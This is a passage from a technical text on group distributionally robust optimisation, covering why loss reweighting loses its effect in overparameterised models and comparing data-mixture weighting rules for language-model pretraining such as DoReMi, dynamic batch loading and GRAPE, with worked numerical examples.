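The algorithms in the previous section lower the worst group's training loss. But a large enough network can bring every group's training loss close to zero, whatever the group weights. Its loss on new data then comes almost entirely from the gap between training loss and true loss, and the algorithms do not use that gap to update the group weights.

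With a penalty on the group weights, the weights return to their reference values as the gaps between the group losses shrink. Without a penalty, once the losses are near zero, the exponentiated-gradient update multiplies every weight by a number very close to 1, so the weights barely change from then on.

The generalisation bound is uninformative here because, as we saw earlier, it allows a gap of M, the largest possible loss, for a class of models that can produce every pattern of losses on the training set. The gap is M for every λ, so weights with a larger effective sample size don't improve the bound.

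### Group DRO with and without a regularised model

Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019 when they fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, on the bird and celebrity photographs, and BERT, an early language model, on the sentence pairs. The smallest groups were the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, the 1,387 of blond men (out of 162,770 celebrity photographs), and the 1,521 sentence pairs (out of 206,175) in which one sentence follows from the other despite a negation word.

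They first trained with the usual settings until the networks fitted the training data, which took up to 300 passes through the bird photographs. They then regularised the model with either a strong L2 penalty or early stopping. The L2 penalty, also called weight decay, adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss, which shrinks the parameters a little at each step. They raised its strength from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for birds and 0.1 for celebrities. With early stopping, they trained for only one pass through the photographs or three through the sentence pairs.

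| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, usual settings | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Birds, strong L2 penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Birds, early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Celebrities, usual settings | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Celebrities, strong L2 penalty | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
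| Celebrities, early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Sentence pairs, usual settings | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Sentence pairs, early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, every model classifies at least 99% of its worst training group correctly, and on two of the three tasks group DRO does no better than ERM on test data. Sagawa and colleagues say the same of the third task, classifying birds, although group DRO is 17 points ahead there and the sampling error for the worst test group is only about two points. Group DRO may be ahead on that task because its weights affected training before the losses fell close to zero.

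Regularising the model without reweighting made the worst group's accuracy much lower on the photographs. Under ERM, a network that cannot fit all its training data gets the rare group wrong, because that group hardly affects the average loss. The early-stopped ERM model for birds had an average accuracy of 93.8% but only 6.7% on its worst group. With the same restriction, group DRO's average accuracy was at most 2.8 points below that of ERM with early stopping. The kind of regularisation also matters, since only early stopping helped BERT. Seven strengths of L2 penalty from 0.01 to 10 left its worst-group accuracy similar or lower than with no penalty.

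Even in a regularised model, the gap between training and test accuracy can vary widely across groups. In the group DRO model for birds with the strong L2 penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a group adjustment, C/√m_k, to each group's loss. With C = 2, which worked best for the birds, the 56 waterbirds on land get 0.27 added to their loss, while a group of 3,000 photographs would get 0.04. With C = 4, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse. The adjustment does not help an unregularised network, because it would move the opponent's weight to the smallest group, whose loss is already near zero and so has almost no gradient to multiply.

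They chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They could balance the validation data for the birds because they had pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves. They warn that tuning would be noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training set, which is what most people have.

### Two kinds of regularisation in one bound

Weight decay and early stopping restrict the model, while the weight penalties described earlier restrict the opponent. A linear model shows how each enters the bound. Suppose its parameter vector has length at most B, its inputs have length at most X, and the loss changes no faster than the model's output. The largest signed sum in the definition of R(λ) is then at most B times the length of the vector Σ_k (λ_k/m_k) Σ_i σ_{k,i} x_{k,i}. The expected squared length of that vector is at most X²·Σ_k λ_k²/m_k, so

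R(λ) ≤ B·X·√(s(λ)/m).

Weight decay lowers B, and a weight penalty lowers the skewness s(λ). For the 10,000 examples in the three-group data and B·X = 10, the complexity term 2R(λ) is at most 0.20 at the sample proportions and 0.71 at equal weights. With B·X = 1, both bounds are ten times smaller. Early stopping has a similar effect to lowering B if we measure B from the initial parameters, because the parameters have less time to move.

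The drawbacks also differ, since strong weight decay raises the training loss, while a strong penalty on the group weights lets the worst group's loss stay high. If B is unrestricted, the bound is useless for any λ, so one has to regularise the model before the choice of weights can matter. For deep networks, bounds of this type are usually far too large to serve as guarantees, but they explain why neither control can replace the other.

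### Why the weights drop out of the final model

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study what happens when training continues until the loss vanishes. They define generalised reweighting as any method that, at each step, gives the training examples weights that sum to one and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This covers ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO.

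Take a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. With example weights q_i, one step is

θ ← θ − η·Σ_i q_i (θ·x_i − y_i)·x_i.

Every step adds multiples of the training inputs to θ, so the total change since the start is always a linear combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every label. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero from the same starting point therefore reaches the same θ.

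Suppose group 1 has one example with input (1, 0, 1) and label 1, and group 2 has one with input (0, 1, 1) and label 0. Whatever positive weights the groups have, training from zero ends at θ = (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), which predicts 1/3 for the new input (0, 0, 1). The model (1, 0, 0) also fits both examples perfectly and predicts 0 for the new input, but training from zero doesn't reach it under any reweighting.

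Zhai and colleagues assume that the weights converge to positive values, to guarantee that the loss goes to zero. Group DRO can satisfy this assumption because each update changes the logarithm of a weight by η times a loss, and the total change stays finite if the losses fall fast enough. In their test on six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), ERM, equal group weights and group DRO all converge to the same 784 parameters. *Contextures* (2025), which restates the theorem, notes that deleting samples, which sets their weight to exactly zero, would change the final parameters. Dropping part of a large group can therefore change the result even when giving it a smaller positive weight does not.

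For neural networks, the proof uses the fact that a very wide network stays close to its starting parameters during training and behaves almost like a linear model. Zhai and colleagues prove that the final predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network differ by at most a constant times width^(−1/4) at any test input of length at most 1. By that rate, halving the difference takes a network 16 times as wide. (They also found a flaw in an earlier proof of the linear approximation, and repaired it by starting the last layer's weights at zero.)

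**With an L2 penalty.** The final model now depends on the weights, but only as far as the penalty keeps the training loss up. In the two-example case, the prediction for the new input is:

| L2 penalty strength | Equal weights | Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

For wide networks, if the regularised model's average training loss ends below ε, its predictions are within a constant times √ε of those of unregularised ERM. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that their group DRO models improved most when regularisation stopped them from fitting the training data perfectly.

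In classification, cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, so the parameters of a linear classifier grow without limit and only their direction converges. The limit is the direction of the max-margin classifier, the one whose smallest margin (distance from the boundary, on the correct side) over the training examples is as large as possible. That definition doesn't involve the example weights. An example with margin z has a loss of about e^(−z), and multiplying the loss by w gives e^(−(z − log w)), which is the same as moving the example log w closer to the boundary. A weight of 100 moves it by 4.6, which matters when z is 5 but hardly at all when z is 500. But margins grow only like the logarithm of training time, so the weights can matter for a long time.

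*Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) extends the result to some networks that are not nearly linear, those whose output quadruples when all the parameters double. Positive weights again change the path of training but not the limiting max-margin problem.

The title of the 2022 paper is broader than its theorems, which cover linear models and extremely wide networks trained for a very long time. For wide networks with cross-entropy, Zhai and colleagues prove only a weak result, which requires an L2 penalty. It guarantees that the network predicts the same class as the max-margin model only on inputs where that model's margin exceeds a constant times 1/√(−log 2ε), where ε is the training loss. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces this threshold by only a third. They accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but cite benchmark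 studies from 2021 in which reweighting methods did not significantly beat ERM even with early stopping.

The theorems also assume that the training loss can approach zero. Sagawa and colleagues point out that generative models usually cannot reach zero loss, so lowering one group's loss can raise another's, and the group weights affect the model throughout training. This applies to a language model trained on most of its text only once or twice.

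### Changing the loss

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the vanishing effect of the weights to the exponential tail of cross-entropy. They replace cross-entropy with a loss that falls like 1/z^α at large margins z. Multiplying this loss by a weight w is the same as dividing the margin by w^(1/α), a factor that stays constant as margins grow. They prove that the final direction of a linear classifier trained with this loss depends on the weights.

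They also prove that the best weights can be much larger than the standard ones. If one class has τ times as many training examples as the other and the test mixture is balanced, the standard weight for a rare example is τ. Their guarantee for α = 1 uses about τ³, so a ten-to-one imbalance gives a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. A rough calculation explains the cube. With very many features, the examples are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier is a sum of the examples with coefficients a_i. Minimising Σ w_i/a_i for a fixed Σ a_i² makes each a_i proportional to w_i^(1/3). The rare class has τ times fewer examples, so its coefficients must be τ times larger to balance the classes, which requires w = τ³.

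In that setting, the test error of the reweighted classifier approaches zero as the data grows, whereas the max-margin classifier's error stays at 1/8 or more. The theorem assumes that the number of features exceeds the cube of the number of examples. In experiments with neural networks on imbalanced sets of photographs, the new loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. The new loss is less useful for language models because they have to output probabilities, for which cross-entropy is the natural loss.

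### Stopping while the weights still matter

With ordinary cross-entropy, reweighting works if training stops early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Under ERM, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it improved on all of them together by step 70.

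They explain this with a model in which every example has its own freely trainable features and the loss is squared error. The time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the label data, which is about √R times higher for common classes, where R is the ratio of class sizes. For R = 10, ERM therefore takes about 3.2 times as long to separate the rare classes from each other as to separate the common ones. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size make the two times equal. Weighted training and ERM reach the same end point, so weighting has this advantage only if training stops before then.

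### Retraining only the last layer

A third way to keep the training loss above zero is to freeze a trained network and refit only its last layer, which is a linear classifier on the network's features. This step often has more examples than parameters, so the classifier cannot fit every example.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, work out the best weight for two classes with normally distributed features and squared loss. If the rare class has a share π of the examples and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, each rare example should get the weight

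(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1)·δ/(2π − δ).

The first part is the usual ratio of class sizes, which is 4 when π = 0.2. The best weight is then 7 at δ = 0.2 and 13 at δ = 0.3. Once δ reaches 2π, no weight equalises the errors of the two classes, so the rare class needs more than half as many examples as there are features. For a layer with 500 inputs, that means over 250 rare examples.

In this regime, weighting also gives a lower worst-class error than discarding data. For π = δ = 0.2 and class centres at a distance of 2 from the midpoint, their formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% when the common class is cut to the size of the rare one.

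Holstege and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the regression example described earlier, where the best weight on the scarce group was below its share of the test mixture. They minimise average squared error on a known mixture, and extra weight on a few examples adds noise. Stromberg and colleagues minimise the error of the worse class. With more features, their classifier can more easily fit the rare examples without moving its boundary for the whole class, so those examples need more weight. Neither formula is safe to apply to a new problem, so it is better to choose the weights on held-out data.

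Holstege and colleagues fit a last-layer classifier with some group weights, measure its loss on held-out data, and use the derivative of that loss to update the group weights by exponentiated gradient. In their version of group DRO, the opponent maximises the held-out group losses, which can remain large when the training losses are small. There are only a handful of group weights, so overfitting them is less of a risk than overfitting the classifier.

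They applied the procedure to five existing methods on the bird, celebrity and sentence-pair data. Unlike Sagawa and colleagues, they did not balance the validation set for birds. The measure that the weights were optimised for improved significantly at the 10% level in 12 of 15 cases. Most gains were small, with five exceeding 1% and the largest reaching 5.61%. On the celebrity photographs, the benefit was greatest with about 10% of the data and smaller at 5%, probably because the validation set had become too small to fit even a few weights.

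### Weight decay in STaR-DRO

In 2026, Fodeh and colleagues tested weight decay while fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter Llama model with STaR-DRO. Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered validation loss in all nine groups, by 0.016 to 0.068. Group losses ranged from about 0.22 to 0.34 before the change and from 0.21 to 0.29 after it. The spread therefore shrank by about a third, although they describe it as roughly a halving.

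This fits the older results, but it is weak evidence for them. The comparison covers only STaR-DRO, so it cannot show whether ordinary fine-tuning would have gained as much. It also gives validation losses without the matching training losses, so we can't tell whether the gap between them shrank. The effect is also surprisingly large for so little weight decay. At each step the optimiser, AdamW, multiplies the parameters by one minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. Fine-tuning made three passes over about 1,270 sentences, three sentences at a time, with a learning rate that fell from 0.0002. Over the whole run, the stronger setting would shrink the trained parameters by only about 1.3%, and the weaker one by a tenth of that. Random variation between runs could explain part of the difference, particularly in a group with only 26 annotations.

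### Comparing the losses group by group

Before trusting any weighting, one can compare training and validation loss in each group. Suppose the three-group model gives these results:

| Group | Training loss | Validation loss | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.20 | 0.21 | None needed |
| Encyclopaedia articles | 0.50 | 0.53 | More weight, if a reference model does better |
| Court judgments | 0.02 | 0.90 | Regularise the model, stop earlier or collect more judgments |

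The judgments have by far the highest loss on new data, but an opponent who sees only the training losses treats them as the easiest group. With the chi-squared penalty and μ = 0.05, the opponent gives them no weight. Anyone who looked only at the weights would wrongly conclude that the model handles the judgments well.

The check takes little extra work:

1. Set aside validation data from every group before training. Keep whole documents together, so that sentences from one judgment don't end up on both sides.
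2. At each checkpoint, compute both losses for each group with the same fixed parameters. A training loss averaged over an epoch includes older, worse versions of the model. This may be why the early-stopped group DRO model for birds had a higher worst-group accuracy on test data than on training data.
3. Work out the standard error of each validation loss. If losses within a group have a standard deviation of 1, then 20 held-out judgments give a standard error of 0.22. That is enough to detect the gap of 0.88 in the table, but detecting a gap of 0.1 would take about 400.
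4. Train an ERM model from the same starting point and compare its validation losses with those of the weighted model. If they match in every group, the weights have had no useful effect, and a different penalty on them is unlikely to change that until the model itself is regularised.

If the validation losses are used to choose the stopping time or the weights, they become biased downward too, so the final comparison needs a separate test set with enough examples from the smallest group.

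## Group DRO rules for weighting language-model training data

Developers train language models on text from many sources, such as web pages, books and computer code, and have to decide how much to draw from each. Ideally they would pick the group weights λ that give the trained model the lowest loss on held-out text. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, point out that searching for these weights directly is often impractical, because evaluating each candidate λ takes a separate training run. Group DRO avoids these repeated runs by moving weight, during a single run, towards whichever group is doing worst.

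Several published rules work this way. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls a method offline if it finds fixed weights before the main training run, typically with a small stand-in model, and online if it changes the weights during that run. Of the rules below, only DoReMi is offline.

### Topics as groups

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) wanted one model that would cope with text whose mix of topics is unknown in advance. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds topics from words that tend to occur together, to identify ten topics, and grouped sentences by their most probable topic. The opponent may give topic k at most (m_k/m)/α of the weight, where m_k/m is the topic's share of the sample. This is conditional value at risk measured from the sample proportions.

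These rules don't compare raw losses, because some topics are harder to predict than others. Suppose the training text is 90% news and 10% restaurant reviews, and no sentence could be both. Let H_n and H_r be the lowest average losses that a model could reach on news alone and on reviews alone. A model that gives reviews a total probability of q, and is otherwise perfect, has an average loss of H_n − log(1 − q) on news and H_r − log q on reviews.

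If H_n exceeds H_r by 5, a modest gap for the loss of a whole sentence, the two losses are equal at q = 0.7%. Group DRO on raw losses would therefore give reviews even less probability than the 10% they get under ERM. Subtracting H_r and H_n from the respective losses makes them equal at q = 1/2.

H_r and H_n are unknown for real text, so Oren and colleagues estimate them with a bigram model for each topic, which predicts each word from the one before it. This simple model overestimates the lowest possible loss. If the overestimate is the same in every topic, the opponent's best λ doesn't change, because all the losses shift by the same constant.

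Training then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the loss on a batch, subtract each topic's bigram loss, and update a running average for each topic.
2. Rank the topics by their running averages. Going down the list, give each topic its full allowance of (m_k/m)/α until the weights add up to one.
3. Multiply the gradient of each sentence by its topic's weight divided by the topic's share of the data, and update the model.

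For example, take three topics with shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, average losses of 40, 30 and 60, and α = 0.2. The allowances are 0.5, 4 and 0.5, so the weights are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. (In the paper's version of this example the shares add up to 1.1, but the answer is the same.) Sentences from the two small topics count five times as much as usual, and the step leaves out the other 80% of the text.

This is the kind of greedy rule that Sagawa and colleagues later found unstable. Oren and colleagues, who also had trouble with small values of α, kept α at 0.2 or above, kept each topic's weight at no less than a tenth of its share, and used a moving average that gradually discounts old losses. Training with this rule produces the robust model itself.

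### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, keep the idea of excess loss but throw the robust model away. They run group DRO on a small model only to find group weights for a much larger one:

1. **Reference model.** Choose reference weights and train a small model on that mixture in the ordinary way. For the Pile, a public collection of 22 kinds of text, they used its default proportions and a model with 280 million parameters.
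2. **Proxy model.** Train a second model of the same size with group DRO, starting from equal group weights. Each batch samples all groups at equal rates whatever the current weights are, and the weights multiply the groups' losses.
3. **Averaging.** Average the group weights over all the steps of the proxy's training.
4. **Main model.** Train the large model, with 8 billion parameters in their main experiments, in the ordinary way on text drawn at the averaged weights.

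Training the two small models takes about 8% of the computation that the large one needs.

At each proxy step, let e_k be the excess loss of group k in the batch. To compute it, take the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss on each token (a word or piece of a word), replace negative differences with zero, and average over the group's tokens. The weights then change by

λ_k ← (1 − c) · λ_k exp(η·e_k) / Σ_j λ_j exp(η·e_j) + c/K.

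The fraction is the usual exponentiated-gradient update. The other terms mix in uniform weights with a small share c, so that no group's weight can fall below c/K. Xie and colleagues set η = 1 and c = 0.001 throughout and did not tune them much.

The reference weights affect only the reference model. The update has no term that pulls λ towards them, whereas a penalty pulls λ towards its reference weights.

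Training reweights losses in the proxy model but resamples text for the main model. An and colleagues showed that reweighting and resampling can behave differently under stochastic gradient descent, so the averaged weights may not affect the large model as they did the small one.

### One update by hand

Take web pages, encyclopaedia articles and court judgments as the three groups, at the first step, when all the weights are 1/3. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the batch contains four tokens from each group:

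| | Web pages | Articles | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy loss minus reference loss, by token | 0.4, −0.2, 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0.4, −0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, −0.5, 0.3, −0.3 |
| Excess loss e_k, after clipping | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Old weight times exp(e_k) | 0.4280 | 0.4973 | 0.3684 |
| Divided by the total, 1.2937 | 0.3308 | 0.3844 | 0.2848 |
| Mixed with equal weights, c = 0.001 | 0.3308 | 0.3843 | 0.2848 |

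The proxy then takes a gradient step on a weighted sum of its average losses, with weights of 0.3308 on the web pages, 0.3843 on the articles and 0.2848 on the judgments. The reference model's losses can be left out of this sum because they don't depend on the proxy's parameters.

Clipping changes the sign of the excess loss for the judgments. The proxy's average loss there is 0.1 lower than the reference model's, but the clipped excess loss is 0.1. Because each token's excess is clipped separately, two models with the same average loss can show a large excess if their losses differ a lot on individual tokens. Xie and colleagues say they clip because the group DRO optimiser needs non-negative losses. The weight update does not require non-negative losses, since adding the same constant to every e_k does not change the renormalised weights.

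A step size of 1 is large: if the excess losses stayed the same for 20 steps, the articles would have about 95% of the weight. If they continued, mixing in equal weights would stop the other weights from vanishing, and the weights would settle at 0.996 for the articles, 0.002 for the web pages and 0.001 for the judgments. A group at the lowest weight can also recover quickly. If its excess loss rises to 0.1 above that of the group with the most weight, its weight catches up in about 80 steps, whereas plain exponentiated gradient took 10,000 in the earlier example of two groups that swapped losses.

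The averaged weights also include the start of training, when the proxy predicts almost uniformly. With 50,000 possible tokens, its loss is about 10.8 on every group, so the excess loss is largest for the group the reference model finds easiest. If the reference losses are 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5, the first update gives the three groups weights of 0.12, 0.33 and 0.55. Over a run of 200,000 steps, as on the Pile, these early weights have little effect on the average, but in a short trial run they might matter more.

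Each batch holds 512 examples, or about 23 from each of the Pile's 22 groups, so each update is noisy. Averaging the weights smooths out much of that noise.

Xie and colleagues also describe an iterated version, which uses the averaged weights as the reference weights for a new reference model and repeats the procedure until no weight changes by more than 0.001. This took three rounds on a second collection of text, the GLaM dataset.

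### Dynamic batch loading

DoReMi needs two extra models before the main run can start. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, avoid both by adjusting the mixture during the main run. They cut LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, down to 2.7 or 1.3 billion by removing parts of the network, then trained the result further on text from seven sources. Cutting had damaged the model unevenly. Its loss was lower on computer code than they would expect from a model of its size, and much higher on one large collection of web text.

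Their remedy, dynamic batch loading, works as follows:

1. Set a reference loss for each group.
2. Every fixed number of steps, measure the model's loss on held-out text from each group. They set aside 2 million tokens per group.
3. Subtract the reference loss and replace a negative result with zero.
4. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of that difference, renormalise, and draw the following batches at the new weights.

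Step 1 does not require training a reference model. Xia and colleagues fit a curve for each group to the losses of LLaMA2 models of different sizes, and use it to predict the loss of a model of the target size trained from scratch. If no such family of models exists, they suggest using the original large model's loss on each group.

The method aims for the model to reach its reference loss in every group at about the same time. The group weights start at the original data proportions when pruning begins, and later training continues from the values they have reached by the end of pruning. The method does not average the group weights, and its output is the trained model.

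The formula has an implicit step size of 1 and no mixing with equal weights. It also clips the difference for the whole group instead of for each token. If the averages in the worked example were validation results, the excess losses would be 0.2, 0.3 and 0. Starting from sample proportions of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, one update gives weights of 0.893, 0.099 and 0.008, so the judgments lose weight once their loss is below their reference loss.

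The rule is sensitive to errors in the reference losses. Suppose the curve predicts a loss for the judgments that is 0.05 lower than the model can reach, while the other groups have met their targets. Then each check multiplies the judgments' weight by exp(0.05) relative to the others, and after about 92 checks their share of the weight has risen from 1% to half. The prediction is a long extrapolation, since the smallest LLaMA2 model is more than five times the size of the 1.3-billion model. A reference loss that is too high is less dangerous, because the group's weight only stops growing too early.

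### GRAPE

The rules so far protect the groups that make up the training data, but developers often care about something else, such as a set of reasoning tests. *GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) therefore uses two sets of weights. Task weights z_1 to z_N set how much each target task counts, and group weights λ set how much text to draw from each source. The opponent chooses only z, while the learner chooses λ and the model's parameters, so a source gains weight because it is useful for the target tasks, not because it is hard.

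The two sides compete over each task's rate of improvement, which is the fall in its loss from one step to the next, divided by its current loss:

r_n = (ℓ_n(θ_t) − ℓ_n(θ_{t+1})) / ℓ_n(θ_t).

The opponent puts weight on the tasks with the lowest r_n, and the learner picks λ to raise the weighted average of the r_n. Trying every λ is impractical, so Fan and colleagues use a first-order approximation. Let g_k be the gradient of the training loss on source k, and let G_{n,k} be the inner product of g_k with the gradient of log ℓ_n. When G_{n,k} is large and positive, a step on text from source k also lowers the loss on task n. With learning rate γ, r_n is about γ·Σ_k λ_k G_{n,k}.

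Adding KL terms that charge both sets of weights for moving away from their *previous* values gives two exponentiated-gradient updates:

- z_n ∝ z_n · exp(−(γ/μ_z) · Σ_k λ_k G_{n,k})
- λ_k ∝ λ_k · exp((γ/μ_λ) · Σ_n z_n G_{n,k})

Here μ_z and μ_λ set how strongly the KL terms resist change. For a small example, suppose that there are two tasks and that G has these values:

| | Web pages | Articles | Judgments |
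|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Legal questions | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With equal starting weights and γ/μ = 1, the first update moves the task weights to 0.492 for science and 0.508 for law, because the current mixture helps slightly less with the legal questions. The source weights become 0.290, 0.373 and 0.337. If G stayed fixed, the game's solution would put half the weight on the articles, half on the judgments and none on the web pages, because an even split of articles and judgments helps more with both tasks than the web pages do.

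Fan and colleagues estimate these quantities from single batches, drawing the task examples from validation sets. They start from equal weights and update both sets of weights every 100 steps. With seven sources and six tasks, this increases the number of gradient computations by about 15%. Because γ appears in both exponents, the weights change more slowly as the learning rate falls, unless μ_z and μ_λ fall with it.

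GRAPE needs no reference model. Dividing by the current loss only partly accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks, although Fan and colleagues say it accounts for them. A task that has reached its lowest possible loss has a rate of improvement of zero, so it gains weight relative to every task that is still improving. Its gradient is also close to zero, so a large weight on it gives the learner almost no information about which sources to prefer. The KL terms slow this drift but do not prevent it, because they have no fixed reference.

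The method's output is the trained model. The source weights form a schedule over training, and Fan and colleagues do not average this schedule into a single mixture for training another model.

### A KL penalty and extrapolation

Cao and colleagues, whose theorem about a single neuron appeared earlier, tested their weight update on a language model by changing one part of dynamic batch loading. They kept the validation checks and reference losses but replaced the exponential step. Their algorithm uses the update described earlier, which combines a KL penalty of strength ν towards equal weights with one of strength 1/η towards the previous weights. With e_k for the clipped excess loss, it is

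λ_k ∝ [λ_k · exp(η·e_k)]^(1/(1+ην)).

Before the weights are used, the algorithm extrapolates them by adding a multiple of their latest change.

With the same excess losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0, equal starting weights, η = 1 and ν = 0.5, dynamic batch loading gives weights of 0.342, 0.378 and 0.280. The penalised update gives 0.340, 0.363 and 0.297, but extrapolating by the full change from the starting weights gives 0.346, 0.393 and 0.261. The first penalised update is therefore more skewed after extrapolation than the unpenalised one.

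If the excess losses never changed, dynamic batch loading would move all the weight to the articles over many updates, while the penalised weights would settle at 0.346, 0.422 and 0.232. The penalty also limits the effect of a wrong reference loss. An error of 0.05 that persists for the whole run raises a group's weight by only about 10% relative to the others.

Because the reference weights are equal, the penalty changes the group weights even when all the excess losses are zero. Starting from 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, one update with the same settings gives 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04, and further updates move the weights towards one third each. Cao and colleagues started their run from the original data proportions, so the penalty would push up the weights of the small sources from the beginning.

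Extrapolation can make a group's weight negative, but the weights here are sampling rates, which cannot be negative. If a weight falls by more than half in one update, adding the full change again takes it below zero. With η = 1 and no penalty, this can happen when the group's excess loss is about 0.7 below that of the others.

The code printed for the experiment is simpler than the algorithm. It adds η times the excess loss to the logarithm of each weight, renormalises, extrapolates, and mixes in a share of equal weights, as DoReMi does. The printed lines include no KL penalty pulling the weights towards equality, so either an earlier line applies it or the experiment used only the mixing.

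The run was also short. Cao and colleagues checked the validation losses every 8.4 million tokens and reported results up to 92.4 million, so there were at most eleven updates. They label the unmodified rule "DoReMi" in their results, but it is dynamic batch loading, which has no proxy model.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What is grouped | What is compared | What limits the weights | Towards what | What is returned |
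|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic rule of Oren and colleagues | Topics found by clustering | Running average of loss minus a bigram model's loss | A cap of 1/α times each topic's share | Sample proportions | The robust model |
| DoReMi | Sources of text | Loss minus a reference model's loss, clipped for each token | No penalty; mixing at c = 0.001 | Equal weights | Averaged weights, used to train a larger model |
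| Dynamic batch loading | Sources of text | Validation loss minus a predicted loss, clipped for each group | No penalty or mixing in the formula | No fixed reference | The trained model |
| GRAPE | Target tasks for the opponent, sources of text for the learner | Each task's rate of improvement | KL terms on both sets of weights | The previous weights | The trained model |
| KL-penalised rule of Cao and colleagues | Sources of text | As in dynamic batch loading | KL penalties in the algorithm; mixing in the printed code | Equal weights, and the previous weights | The trained model |

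## Which guarantees the language-model rules keep

None of the rules for weighting language-model data has a proof that covers a language model. Cao and colleagues prove their guarantee for a single neuron, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence result for GRAPE assumes strong convexity. Which guarantees from the general theory can still apply to a rule depends on how the rule limits the weights, what it returns and what it compares.

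### How far the weights can go

The generalisation bound for a mixture loosens as its skewness rises, so a rule needs to limit skewness to keep a useful bound. The table shows how much skewness the published formulas allow for 22 groups, the number in the Pile. The figures are deduced from the formulas, not reported in the papers, and they measure skewness relative to equal weights, which assumes that every group has the same amount of text.

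| Rule | Largest weight on one group | Largest skewness (maximum 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic rule of Oren and colleagues, α = 0.2 | 0.23 | under 5 |
| DoReMi, c = 0.001 | 0.999 | 21.96 |
| Dynamic batch loading, GRAPE | approaches 1 | approaches 22 |
| KL penalty towards equal weights, M = ν | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| KL penalty towards equal weights, M = 2ν | 0.26 | 2.4 |
| KL penalty towards equal weights, M = 4ν | 0.72 | 11.6 |

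DoReMi's mixing step keeps every group's weight above 0.001/22 but allows the other 99.9% of the total weight to go to one group. The weights that Xie and colleagues published for the Pile are less extreme, with 61% on the web-text group Pile-CC. The skewness of these weights is 8.5 measured from equal weights and 4.4 measured from the Pile's default proportions. The smallest weight, 0.0018, is about 40 times the minimum, so the mixing step probably had little effect on the result.

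GRAPE's KL terms only slow changes in the weights, whereas a KL penalty towards equal weights limits how unequal they can become. In the penalised solution, λ_k is proportional to exp(L_k/ν), so the ratio of any two weights is exp((L_j − L_k)/ν), which is at most exp(M/ν) if the losses lie between 0 and M. The gradual update also stays within this limit at every step if it starts from equal weights. If the logarithm of a ratio is at most M/ν before an update, it is at most (M/ν + ηM)/(1 + ην) afterwards, which equals M/ν.

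This helps more when M is small. With raw cross-entropy, M = 17.7 and ν = 0.5, the limit on the ratio is e^35, which is too large to have any practical effect. If the rule instead compares excess losses that differ by at most 0.5, the limit is e for the same ν. The extrapolation step of Cao and colleagues can push the ratio past the limit, and their printed code may leave out the penalty.

Wei and colleagues exclude DoReMi from their guarantee because it does not limit its weights, but adding a penalty would not restore the guarantee. The last term of their bound is at least 300·d·M·log(n)/n, where n is the number of examples and d measures the complexity of the model class. The DoReMi runs on the Pile used about 100 million sequences, so the bound is informative only if d is below about 18,500. The small model has 280 million parameters, and d usually grows at least as fast as the number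 of parameters.

### Keeping the weights and discarding the model

The convergence proof for the standard group DRO loop applies to the average of the models produced during training, but DoReMi keeps only the average of the domain weights. For convex losses, an argument for this can be deduced from the inequality in the proof, though Xie and colleagues do not give it.

Let v be the min-max value, θ̄ the averaged model, λ̄ the averaged weights and g the proof's limit on the remaining error. The inequality is

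max_λ h(θ̄, λ) ≤ min_θ h(θ, λ̄) + g.

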